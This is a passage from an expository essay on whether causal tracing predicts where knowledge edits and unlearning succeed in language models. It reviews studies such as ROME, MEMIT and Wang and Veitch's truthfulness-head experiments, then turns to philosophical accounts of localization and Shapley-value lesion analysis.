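Inserting a false fact differs from causal tracing in several ways. Tracing starts from a noisy prompt and measures the recovery of the right answer, whereas the edit starts from a normal prompt and promotes a wrong one. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four other tasks, to see whether tracing would predict success at something more like itself:

| Task | Prompt | Aim of the edit |
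|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original task) | Normal | Make "Sweden" likely |
| Tracing Reversal | Normal | Make likely the answer that the model gives when noise hides the subject |
| Fact Erasure | Normal | Make "Spain" unlikely |
| Fact Amplification | Normal | Make "Spain" even more likely |
| Fact Forcing | Noise on the subject | Make "Spain" likely |

Fact Erasure seems especially likely to depend on location, since removing a fact would presumably require finding it first. Fact Forcing has little practical use, but it has the same input and aim as causal tracing. It changes weights to bring back the answer, whereas tracing restores states.

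The next table gives the percentage of the variance in the rewrite score that the layer alone accounted for, followed by the percentage points that tracing added:

| Task | Fine-tuning, one layer | Fine-tuning, five layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | 75.6 + 0.2 | 77.5 + 0.2 | 94.7 + 0.1 | 67.7 + 0.1 |
| Tracing Reversal | 29.4 + 0.2 | 75.1 + 0.1 | 29.4 + 1.5 | 21.2 + 0.6 |
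| Fact Erasure | 64.3 + 0.3 | 69.8 + 0.2 | 85.7 + 0.0 | 92.5 + 0.0 |
| Fact Amplification | 38.3 + 1.0 | 42.4 + 1.1 | 88.0 + 0.0 | 90.5 + 0.1 |
| Fact Forcing | 69.7 + 2.7 | 63.4 + 3.2 | 42.2 + 0.3 | 34.5 + 0.9 |

(For one-layer fine-tuning in Tracing Reversal, the paper's main chart gives 29.4 for the layer alone and its appendix gives 6.7.)

Tracing helped most with Fact Forcing, where it added at most 3.2 points. With thousands of edits, even an effect this small is statistically significant. The noisy prompt is the likely cause, because the other tasks varied the target answer and the direction of the change without producing a similar effect. Tracing measures recovery from noise, so it makes sense that its results would help show how to edit a model to cope with noise. Even for Fact Forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following each fact's trace.

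For Fact Erasure, which aims to make the model less likely to give the right answer, tracing added at most 0.3 points. Knowing where a trace peaked was almost no help with this task in these experiments.

### How an edit might override a fact

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override what the rest of the model adds, even if it leaves the original fact in place. They sum this up as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

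A toy example shows how an edit could work equally well at layers that tracing ranks differently. Suppose three layers add 1, 4 and 1 units to the score of "Spain", for a total of 6. Tracing would single out the second layer. But an edit at any of the three layers that adds 8 units to the score of "Sweden" puts it 2 units ahead, because the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter. If these are the only possible answers, "Sweden" gets a probability of 0.88 in each case.

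Now suppose that the edit also erases what the edited layer used to add. "Sweden" then leads by 6 if the edit is in the second layer, but only by 3 if it is in the first or third. The traced layer is the best place to edit, but the rewrite scores can hide this advantage because the probabilities, 0.998 and 0.95, are both close to the maximum of 1.

The toy model leaves out most of what happens between an edit and an answer. It treats the layers as independent, but in a transformer each layer works on what the earlier ones have produced. Swapping a model's layers around badly damages its performance, which is why Hase and colleagues would be surprised if their own explanation were right. Later layers have to be able to use the new information, and some may counteract it, as counterweights do in ablation experiments. The toy model also has only one token position, so it wrongly predicts that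 an edit to the last layer would work. It adds a fixed amount, whereas ROME searches for a value that makes the false answer likely and so can make up for a poor location with a larger change. Finally, it ignores side effects, which may be worse at some layers than at others even if the edit succeeds at all of them.

A rival explanation is that an early edit changes how the model represents the university, so that a later layer looks up "Sweden" where it used to look up "Spain". The edit would then redirect the model's normal recall process and would not have to outweigh it.

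The layer at which the new answer appears can help distinguish the two explanations. Benz and colleagues looked for it in GPT-2 XL by converting the residual stream into token scores after every layer, which the model itself does only after the last one. For the prompt "Elon Musk was born in", the first token related to South Africa was "Cape", which entered the top ten at layer 39. "South" ranked first at layer 42. After they used ROME at layer 17 to change the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" ranked first by layer 24. If the edit had redirected the normal process of recall, we would expect the new answer to appear at about the same depth as the old one. Its earlier appearance fits the override explanation better, but this is one fact in one model, and the experiment did not test whether the later layers were still promoting South Africa.

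### Averages across layers and individual facts

Before this work, Meng and colleagues had found that edits to GPT-2 XL carried over best to new wordings near the layers where the average tracing effect peaked. That can be true even if the trace of a single fact says nothing about where to edit it. Here is an invented example with two facts:

| | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
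| Fact A, tracing effect | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Fact B, tracing effect | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| *Average tracing effect* | *0.25* | *0.45* | *0.10* |
| Fact A, rewrite score | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Fact B, rewrite score | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| *Average rewrite score* | *0.70* | *0.90* | *0.50* |

The average tracing effect and the average edit score rank the layers in the same order. But for fact B, the tracing effect is largest in the early layer, where an edit scores 0.60, while an edit to the middle layer scores 0.95. In both layers, the fact with the larger tracing effect is harder to edit.

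The GPT-J results show a weak version of this pattern. In Fact Forcing with five-layer fine-tuning, the tracing effect alone explained 10 per cent of the variance in the rewrite score, but it added only 3.2 percentage points once the edited layer was accounted for. Tracing therefore mostly predicted which layers tend to work for every fact.

Park and Jo edited two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, in a window of four neighbouring layers that they moved through each model one layer at a time. They then compared the edits' success rates with the average tracing effects across window positions. The rank correlation, which depends only on how the two measures order the positions, was .98 in LLaDA and .33 in Dream. In Dream, the tracing effects fell after the early-to-middle layers, but edits kept working well across a much wider range.

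A faulty trace is unlikely to explain the low figure for Dream. Two other methods of locating facts, one based on gradients and one that disabled ten MLP layers at a time, each produced a profile that correlated with the trace at .98. The three methods agreed on which layers the model relies on to recall facts, but those layers were a poor guide to where edits would work.

The .98 rank correlation in LLaDA is also weaker support for tracing than it appears. Neighbouring editing windows share three of their four layers, which makes the curve smooth, and any two smooth curves that fall towards the last layer will have a high rank correlation. Park and Jo also traced one set of facts and edited another, so their figures can't show whether tracing an individual fact predicts where an edit to it works.

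The best token to edit can also differ from the one with the strongest tracing effect. In DiffuGPT-m, a smaller diffusion model, the tracing effect was strongest at the subject's first token, but edits there succeeded for only 62 per cent of facts, compared with 91 per cent at the subject's last token. Park and Jo chose the layers for their main experiments by trying them rather than from the traces.

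### Choosing layers by tracing in 2026

Other researchers still choose layers by tracing. *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this for OLMo-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-3, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and introduces a way to protect a model's other abilities during editing. With this protection, Qwen-3 still solved 79.9 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems after 20,000 edits, compared with 10.9 per cent under the usual method. But good results at traced layers don't show that tracing chose well unless researchers also try other layers.

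Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried other layers in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*. They edited rules from mathematics and physics, which the model could express as a formula, a description or a worked instance. For example, they taught models the false rule that the geometric mean of *a* and *b* is √(*a* + *b*), which makes the mean of 16 and 9 equal 5 instead of 12. In GPT-J, the tracing effects for formulas and descriptions peaked in layers 2 to 4, and those for instances peaked in layers 13 to 15. Three newer models showed a similar division. They therefore edited formulas and descriptions together in early layers, and instances separately in middle layers.

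Averaged over the four models, this beat the strongest competing method by 50 percentage points on a measure of consistency across the three forms, and by 14 points on applying the new rule to numbers. The results for Qwen2-7B suggest how much of this came from the choice of layers:

| Method | Consistency across forms | Applying the rule to numbers |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, editing each form on its own | 19.6 | 39.9 |
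| All three forms, at the usual layers | 82.5 | 50.6 |
| All three forms, at the traced layers | 84.9 | 63.9 |
| Full method, with a shared edit for formulas and descriptions | 87.6 | 64.6 |

Most of the gain in consistency appeared before Wang and colleagues used the traced layers, and probably came from editing all three forms in the same model. Moving the edits to the traced layers added 13 points in applying the rule to numbers, and 5 points in LLaMA-3-8B. This is some of the best evidence that tracing can help with editing, but they did not test a mismatched arrangement, with instances in the early layers and formulas in the middle ones. The edits may have worked better because putting them in two separate places reduced interference between them, not because tracing had picked the right places.

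*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a smaller comparison, using an auxiliary network to edit Gemma3, a model that handles both images and text. Edits succeeded 94.8 per cent of the time in the last three layers, 95.2 per cent in layers chosen by tracing, and 96.0 per cent in layers chosen separately for each input. The differences were larger on a finer-grained measure of how well edits generalized, at 70.9, 75.0 and 76.3 respectively.

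Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) report the most direct test on a newer and larger model in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*. They used a variant of ROME to edit each fact at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B, which has twice as many parameters as GPT-J. They then compared the results from the best layer for each fact with those from the best single layer for the whole dataset. On ZSRE, Gemma3-12B produced almost 100 per cent of the new answers' tokens correctly with the best layer for each fact, and 97.6 per cent with the single layer. Even a method that always picked the best layer for each fact could therefore have added only 2.3 points. On WikiBio, where the new answers are long statements about people, the figures were 93.0 and 85.4 per cent, so such a method would be more useful there.

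Datta and colleagues also used tracing to choose one layer for each dataset. On ZSRE, they compared it with layers picked at random and with a method of their own based on gradients. Their method computes how the model's errors on the old and the new answer would change with each layer's weights, and prefers layers where both gradients are large and point the same way. The percentages of correct tokens were:

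| Model | Random layers | Layer chosen by tracing | Layer chosen by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 85.4 | 96.7 | 98.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 95.8 | 95.9 | 96.3 |
| Gemma3-12B | 82.0 | 85.8 | 95.4 |

Tracing beat chance in all three models, though only barely in LLaMA2-7B, and the random figures are averages over only three layers. This is consistent with the results from GPT-J, because a method can pick a reasonable layer for a whole dataset without predicting anything about single facts. Datta and colleagues did not compare traces with edits fact by fact, so their results don't show whether individual traces are more informative in larger models. Hase and colleagues had warned that their conclusions might not hold for models larger than GPT-J.

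The best layer to edit also depends on what the edit is for. In Gemma3-12B, the best layer on ZSRE was 18 for answering the original question, 40 for answering a reworded one and 11 for leaving unrelated answers alone. An average trace has one highest peak, which can match at most one of these layers.

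## What a successful edit or erasure shows about location

Even if locating a fact is little help in editing it, a successful edit might still show where the fact was. Researchers often infer that a model stored a fact at a particular site because changing that site changed the model's answer as intended. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, describe the usual procedure. Researchers use some method to pick a likely site, record the model's internal states there, edit those states and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. If it does, they count this as evidence that the site was responsible for the behaviour.

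This evidence is weak because success at one site gives no information about other sites, as Hase and colleagues had also warned. Let $q$ be the probability that an edit works at a site that does not hold the knowledge, and suppose that an edit at the right site always works. A success then multiplies the odds that the researchers have found the right site by $1/q$. The odds rise fivefold if edits elsewhere work one time in five, but by only about 2 per cent if they work 98 per cent of the time. ROME's results in GPT-J were close to the second case, since ROME could change nearly any fact at eight of the nine layers tested.

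To estimate $q$, researchers have to fit the editing method to the other sites as carefully as they fitted it to the favoured one. A method that suits the favoured site can make the others look useless even when a different edit would have worked there.

### Truthfulness at randomly chosen heads

Wang and Veitch studied a case where the evidence for a location looked strong. They examined how Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of 32 layers), gives truthful answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

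An earlier method, Inference-Time Intervention, had located truthfulness in 16 attention heads. It trains a simple classifier (a probe) on each head's output to tell truthful answers from false ones, and picks the heads with the most accurate probes. While the model writes an answer, the method adds to each chosen head's output a vector that points from the head's average output for false answers to its average for truthful ones. This made the model more truthful. When Wang and Veitch added vectors in the same way to 16 random sets of 16 heads, it often had no noticeable effect, and the difference between chosen and random heads was statistically significant (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

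But this comparison favours the chosen heads, because the method uses the same outputs to pick the heads and to compute the vectors. If a head's outputs barely distinguish truthful answers from false ones, its vector will be mostly noise, even if a different vector would have worked well in that head.

Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best edit at each site by training it. The training raised the probability of truthful answers relative to false ones, up to a set margin. At each layer, the edit adds the following to the residual stream:

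$$(a \cdot o) \sum_{h \in H} W_h b_h$$

Here $H$ is the set of chosen heads, $b_h$ is the vector added to the output of head $h$, and $W_h$ is the matrix that maps that head's output into the residual stream. The vector $o$ is the concatenated outputs of all the heads in the layer, and the scalar $a \cdot o$ sets the strength of the edit. Training finds $a$ and $b$.

With these edits, the 16 chosen heads did about as well as training all the heads, but the random sets often did just as well, including sets that had done almost nothing under the earlier method. Without the random sets, the first result would have seemed the best evidence for a location that one could hope for. Wang and Veitch then tested 24 single heads picked at random. Five matched the result of training all the heads, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If this small sample is typical, about 200 heads in the model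 would each pass this test as the location of truthfulness.

The single-head result is a little weaker than it sounds because, although the edit writes through one head, $a$ can draw on every head in the layer to set the strength. The chosen heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which depend on the probabilities that the model gives to fixed answers, so they may have some special connection to truthfulness that does not show in the text the model writes. The reverse inference still fails, because an edit's success did not distinguish the chosen heads from random ones.

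### An edit through a dormant pathway

An edit can also succeed by creating a route to the answer that the intact model does not use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when researchers change a state along only one direction. If $h$ is the state on one input, $h'$ the state on another and $v$ a direction of length one, the patched state is

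$$h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

Everything at right angles to $v$ stays the same. Their example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input to its output. Units 1 and 3 each hold the input, and unit 2 is always 0. The output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, so unit 1 has no effect on it. The table shows what happens when researchers patch a run on the input 1 with the state from a run on the input 5, using the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally:

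| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output is now 5, as if the patched direction carried the input through the network. In the intact network, unit 3 carries the input. The patch uses information from unit 1, which is disconnected from the output, to activate unit 2, which is connected to the output but normally dormant. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion.

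MLP layers have plenty of room for it. In GPT-2 small, each one turns 3,072 hidden values into 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden state have no effect on what it adds to the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues tested for the illusion in the task where the model has to choose between "Mary" and "John". They trained one direction in the hidden state of the MLP in layer 8, and another in the residual stream after that layer, to switch the model's preference between the names. These are the average reductions in the right name's lead, where anything above 100 per cent puts the wrong name ahead:

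| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and patching the whole state slightly favored the right name. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which can't contain anything learned about names.

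They found the same pattern with facts in GPT-2 XL. They showed that, in many of its middle layers, a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention along one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. They concluded that ROME can work by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer stores the fact. This would explain why ROME succeeds in layers where tracing finds little effect.

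Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion" because they saw such directions as ordinary facts about how networks represent information. They also thought the evidence from GPT-2 small was weak, since patching the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2 per cent of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component can matter without changing the answer by itself, because several components usually contribute to it.

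Wu and colleagues also applied the test to unit 3 in the small network, which everyone agrees is the real pathway. When they removed the disconnected part of its direction, patching gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the real pathway seemed to fail the test. But the remaining part was shorter than length one, and rescaling it to length one, as the patching formula requires, gives 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because a network with a single output has only one direction that affects that output. The network is therefore too small for the test to tell the two directions apart, and the results from GPT-2 are better evidence. Whatever one calls the effect, patching along the MLP direction changed the answer in a way that the layer's normal activity did not.

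### Knowledge neurons and the return of old facts

In an influential use of the reverse inference, Damai Dai and colleagues argued in 2022 that a model stores a fact in a handful of MLP neurons, typically two to five, which they called "knowledge neurons". As evidence, they set those neurons to zero, which made the right answer less likely and left other answers largely unaffected. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu, Liu and colleagues applied the same method to grammar in BERT, an early language model, and found one neuron for singular words such as "this" and another for plural words such as "these". Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it did the same to "scattered", which is not plural but tends to appear with plural nouns. Suppressing the neurons overturned at most 5.2 per cent of the model's choices. ROME edits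 changed answers far more reliably but did not carry over well to other wordings of the same fact. After an edit that moved Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. Niu and colleagues concluded that MLP neurons store patterns in the use of words, which do not amount to knowledge.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether an edit removes the old fact. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, they edited thousands of facts in three models with ROME and MEMIT, then trained a single mask to restore the original answers by setting a fixed selection of the edited layer's weights to zero. For ROME in GPT-2 XL, a mask that removed 10 per cent of those weights made the original answer more probable than the new one in 82 per cent of edits it had not been trained on. Across the models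 and methods, the figure ranged from 68 to 82 per cent. The mask could not have learned the answers to these edits, so the edited models must have kept enough information to produce them.

Holmov and colleagues traced the edits' success to attention in later layers, which focuses too strongly on the edited signal and so suppresses the old fact. When they applied the mask before editing, the success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent. This fits the explanation that edits override facts without erasing them, but it does not show that the old facts were in another layer. ROME adds a change to the existing matrix, and the mask left most of that matrix intact, so the old fact could have survived in the edited layer.

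### Erasing facts from a known location

Unlearning is the attempt to remove knowledge, such as personal data, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Many methods change only the parameters that seem to store the knowledge, to try to preserve everything else the model has learned. If a fact has a location, erasing it there should work better than erasing it elsewhere.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested this on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, a tenth of which the model had to forget. Each hidden unit in an MLP layer has a value vector, and the layer's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its unit's activity. The researchers changed 10 per cent of the value vectors in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B. Three existing methods for choosing which vectors to change all did worse than random choice.

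The methods might simply have picked the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues made a model whose storage site they knew:

1. They trained it on the 90 per cent of the answers that it should keep, changing all its weights.
2. They picked 10 per cent of its value vectors at random and trained it on the remaining answers, changing only those vectors.
3. They made it unlearn these answers by changing either the same vectors or an equal number of others.

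They scored the whole course of unlearning by how well the model forgot the target answers while keeping the rest. Higher scores are better, and each is an average over five repetitions:

| Unlearning method | Llama, storage site | Llama, other vectors | OLMo2, storage site | OLMo2, other vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
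| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

None of the differences was significant (all p > 0.3). Five repetitions could miss a small advantage, but the scores make a large one unlikely. Lee and colleagues also tried a more direct form of unlearning in Llama. They trained the vectors to make every MLP layer's output match that of the model from step 1, which had never seen the target answers. The other vectors could do this about as well as those at the storage site.

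The result makes sense if unlearning can cancel knowledge as well as erase it. Suppose the storage vectors add 3 units to the score of an answer. Training can reduce that contribution to 0, or it can change other vectors so that they add −3. The model's answers will be the same either way.

### Erasing facts where the model looks them up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found that the choice of where to edit did matter. They compared two ways of choosing in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. One used causal tracing and similar methods, which pick components by their effect on the final answer. The other changed only the lookup layers, the MLP layers that add information about the subject, and left alone the later components that extract the answer from that information.

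For facts about which sport an athlete plays, the researchers looked for the layers where probes became much better at reading the right sport from the model's internal state. For facts from CounterFact, they first found the components that write the answer directly, then the MLP layers that affect the answer through those components. They gave the lookup, tracing and random sites the same number of trainable parameters and trained each set so that the model would give new answers.

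Edits at many sites could make a model give the new answer to the original prompt, so the tests that followed were more informative. Guo and colleagues edited models to change the sports they gave for 16 or 64 athletes, then asked multiple-choice questions. Only the edits to the lookup layers carried over to a meaningful extent. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes to see whether knowledge of the other half would return. Up to 63 per cent of it returned after edits at sites chosen by causal tracing, compared with about 20 per cent after edits to the lookup layers.

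Probes gave similar results. After edits based on causal tracing, the researchers could still use probes to recover almost all the original sports from the early layers, but they recovered far fewer after edits to the lookup layers. This is weaker evidence than the retraining, since they had also used probes to choose the lookup layers for these facts. The retraining result also comes from a single task. In the other tasks, the site that Guo and colleagues edited made little difference to how easily the old answers could be brought back.

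### Why the two studies disagree

Lee and colleagues measured what the model forgot and kept during unlearning, and Guo and colleagues also tried to bring the knowledge back. If unlearning cancels a contribution of 3 to the answer by adding one of −3, the model passes the first test, but more training that weakens the −3 to −1 gives the answer back 2 units. If unlearning removes the original 3 instead, no hidden contribution remains for more training to uncover.

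The two studies also compared different kinds of site. Lee and colleagues scattered their storage vectors at random through the model, so other vectors in the same layers could cancel their output as soon as it appeared. The sites in Guo's study belonged to different stages of recall. A change to the extraction stage can leave the fact available to other components, which may be why those edits failed on multiple-choice questions. Lee's result therefore shows that the choice of value vectors within a layer matters little, at least for the model's immediate answers, but it does not show that all stages of recall are equally good places to erase a fact.

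In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) stored knowledge in known weights and tried to recover it after unlearning. They taught models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters the personal details of six groups of invented people. Each group's details could change only its own randomly chosen 5 per cent of the eligible weights. They then made the models unlearn the details of three groups. They measured precision as the chance that a randomly chosen storage weight showed more sign of the unlearning than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

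In the smaller model, a leading method called SimNPO removed email addresses almost as well as a method given the locations of the weights that stored them, but its precision was 0.515, compared with 0.915 for the informed method. When the researchers then trained the models on other people's details and asked for the forgotten ones up to 200 times, the informed method leaked the fewest email addresses. The storage weights were scattered at random, as in Lee's experiment, which suggests that the harder test explains more of the disagreement than the layout of the sites does.

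However, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the informed method did for phone numbers and driver's licences, and with another imprecise method the larger model leaked no phone numbers. The informed method also used a different training objective from SimNPO, so the comparison changed both the location and the objective. Using the same objective on the storage weights and on an equal number of random weights, as Lee and colleagues did, would isolate the effect of location.

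Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, likewise argue that researchers should examine a model's parameters as well as its behaviour after unlearning. But it is still unsettled how much the location of stored knowledge should determine which weights to change. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats the choice of weights as a separate decision, which researchers may need to revise as unlearning proceeds.

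## What would justify a claim about location

### Localization as a fallible first guess

Lesions, tracing and edits often fail as evidence of location, but Ylikoski argues in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization* that we should not give up assigning functions to parts. He draws on *Discovering Complexity*, a 1993 book in which Bechtel and Robert Richardson treat localization as a heuristic, a rule of thumb that, like those Wimsatt lists, saves effort but fails systematically when its assumptions are false.

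The main assumption behind a claim about location is that the system is "nearly decomposable", a term from the economist Herbert Simon. In such a system, a component's behaviour depends more on its own subsystem than on other subsystems, so researchers can study one subsystem at a time.

Ylikoski distinguishes two ways of using the heuristic. A direct localization assigns a whole ability to one part, as Gall did with his organs of the mind. Even a correct one explains little, because it identifies which part produces the ability but not how it does so. A complex localization first divides the ability into simpler operations and then looks for the parts that carry them out. Those parts may be scattered, and each may serve several abilities.

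On this view, a direct localization can teach researchers more by failing than by succeeding. A simple guess can be wrong in only a few ways, so they have a good chance of finding out why it failed. For example, if knocking out the zebrafish gene egfl7 had caused the same severe defects as knocking it down, researchers might have called it a gene for blood vessels and stopped there. Because the knockout didn't cause those defects, they went on to discover the compensation and its trigger.

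But researchers can learn from a failure only if they notice it. Each "Donkey Kong transistor" in Jonas and Kording's microchip study looks like a successful direct localization, so someone who knew only that result would have no reason to look further.

Ylikoski suggests that if localization keeps failing, researchers may have misidentified the ability they are trying to locate. "The visual system", for example, may be a collection of mostly independent systems. Researchers could also give up the idea that the brain has separable parts, but Ylikoski thinks nobody knows how to study a system that cannot be divided. This is a practical reason to keep looking for parts, but it isn't evidence that they exist.

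### What counts as a part's function

Neuroscientists agree that the brain has no "tennis forehand area", but they don't agree on why. Rathkopf (2013) argues in *Localization and Intrinsic Function* that the reason is that a forehand is a behavioural task, and no brain area has a behavioural task as its main function.

He calls a function "task-bound" if its description depends on a type of experimental task, and he thinks neuroscientists propose too many such functions. By 1984 there were already 20 theories about the hippocampus. According to one, it maps space, because rats need it to remember where a platform is hidden under cloudy water. According to another, it inhibits behaviour, because rats with certain damage there do not freeze when they sense danger. Each theory fits the experiments that inspired it, and researchers can keep adding functions by inventing new tasks.

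A more general description does not solve the problem. Some theorists say that the whole brain predicts sequences, so saying that the hippocampus does this cannot explain why it has a layered structure found nowhere else in the mammalian brain.

Rathkopf proposes describing what a brain area does to the signals that pass through it, in the form "area A transforms signal S in manner W". One theory of this kind holds that the hippocampus links patterns of activity too dissimilar for other areas to associate. Such a description doesn't include a task, so it doesn't have to change with each new experiment. Rathkopf admits that his proposal is partly speculative.

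It works well in the cases that mislead lesion researchers. "Switches a current" describes a transistor whatever program is running, while "starts Donkey Kong" describes it only in terms of one task. "Supplies a steady voltage" describes a radio's power supply without reference to music. But removing a part doesn't show that it switches a current or supplies a steady voltage. To find W, researchers have to compare what enters the part with what leaves it.

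Even an exact description of what a part does may not be enough to justify a claim about location. Researchers already know the transformation that each MLP layer in an open language model performs, because they have both of its matrices. But the matrices contain millions of numbers, and researchers can't tell from those alone whether the layer looks up which city a landmark is in. For that, they need a much shorter description that is still accurate.

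Burnston (2019), in *Getting over Atomism*, doubts that one transformation can cover everything a brain area does. His main example is MT, an area of the visual cortex that neuroscientists usually describe as processing motion. About 94 per cent of its cells also respond selectively to depth. Their activity predicts how animals judge depth, and researchers can change those judgements by stimulating the area electrically. Burnston sees no good single description that covers both motion and depth and still distinguishes MT from other visual areas.

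Some philosophers, whom Burnston calls holists, argue that if a part's function changes with context, or depends on constant interaction with other parts, researchers cannot explain the system by assigning functions to its parts. Burnston replies that this refutes only atomism, the view that each part has a function one can specify with little reference to the rest of the system. His alternative, contextualism, requires that researchers be able to say what a part does within a given context, and that parts differ in how their functions change from one context to another.

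An experiment on monkeys shows how this could work. Ryan Canolty and colleagues recorded the same cells in the motor cortex while the monkeys reached for a target and while they moved a cursor using signals from an electrode in the brain. The timing of the cells' firing followed a background rhythm in both tasks, but the pattern differed between them. Each pattern recurred whenever the monkeys repeated that task. Burnston concludes that the cells had one function in each context. He acknowledges that most studies of this kind are correlational.

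Contextualism is a good answer to the holists, but it does not make the localization inference valid. When the effect of a lesion changes with context, the part's function may have changed, or only the importance of that function. In the greenhouse example, gene A's function stayed the same while the effect of losing it changed. A lesion study cannot distinguish this from a case like area MT, which seems to process different information in different tasks.

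The lesion also changes the context, as in Gregory's radio, so a contextualist has another reason not to assume that the remaining parts still do what they did before.

Burnston accepts that some systems may be too tightly integrated for researchers to separate the relevant context from everything that came before it. He thinks experiments should settle whether this is true, one system at a time.

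### Three claims about where a fact is

A researcher who says that a fact is in a certain part of a language model may mean any of three things:

| Claim | What it means | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Representational localization | One can read the information from a few units | The readout works on new examples, and works better than a readout from other groups of units of the same size |
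| Causal localization | Intervening on a few units changes the behaviour that depends on the fact | The change is specific, other abilities survive, and researchers state whether they tested necessity or sufficiency |
| Editable localization | Changing the weights in a small region changes the knowledge | The new answer carries over to other wordings and spares other facts. To show that the region is special, the edit must also beat equally large edits elsewhere |

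Claims about where a fact can be read, which part of the model is needed to recall it, and where it can be edited can be true of different places. Suppose a model looks up a landmark's city in layer 10, and a neuron in layer 12 copies the city, but no later part uses the copy. A probe would find the city in the neuron, and an ablation would show that layer 10 matters. An edit to layer 15 could still change the answer by adding another city's name strongly enough to override the first. All three results would be correct, but it would be a mistake to use any of them as evidence for one of the other claims.

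Researchers have found such differences in real models. Sharma and Le found that a language model represented demographic information strongly in early layers, but interventions on that information affected its behaviour mostly in later ones. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in a translation model with 48 attention heads. Some heads with easily interpreted patterns were dispensable, while some with obscure patterns were critical. Hase and colleagues' experiments are the clearest evidence that causal and editable localization can differ. Researchers have studied the relation between representational and editable localization the least.

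Whether information has a compact location also depends on the units used to describe the network. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, meaning a combination of activity across many neurons. Information may then be spread over thousands of neurons but still lie along one direction. Someone who looked only at single neurons would wrongly conclude that it had no compact location. This mistake is an example of a broader fallacy Wimsatt described about favoured ways of dividing a system.

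A claim about location should therefore specify the units, how many of them it covers, and which prompts count as tests of the fact. Even then, none of the three kinds of localization establishes that a part performs the lookup. For example, a part that only keeps the system running, as a power supply does in a radio, would also pass the causal test for necessity.

### Removing parts in combination

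Single lesions are especially misleading when parts can replace one another. Suppose function F requires part P and at least one of parts A and B. Removing P stops F, but removing only A or only B does not, because the other remains. A researcher who removed one part at a time would conclude that only P matters.

Multi-lesion analysis avoids this by testing the parts in combination. *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks* introduced a version in 2004 that uses the Shapley value, a part's average contribution over all the orders of rebuilding the system. In the example there are six orders, and in each of them one part completes the system:

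| Order of adding parts | Part that makes F possible |
|---|---|
| P, A, B | A |
| P, B, A | B |
| A, P, B | P |
| A, B, P | P |
| B, P, A | P |
| B, A, P | P |

P completes the system in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. A and B each get 1/6. The general formula, which *Neuron Shapley* (2020) applies to neurons in artificial networks, is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

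Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ parts, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out part $i$, and $V(S)$ is how well the system performs with only the parts in $S$. A part that never makes a difference scores zero, and two parts that always make the same difference get the same score. If performance is zero with every part removed, the scores add up to the performance of the intact system.

The scores show that A and B contribute, but not that they can replace each other. To find that out, researchers can compare the value of the pair, treated as one part, with the value of each member when the other is missing:

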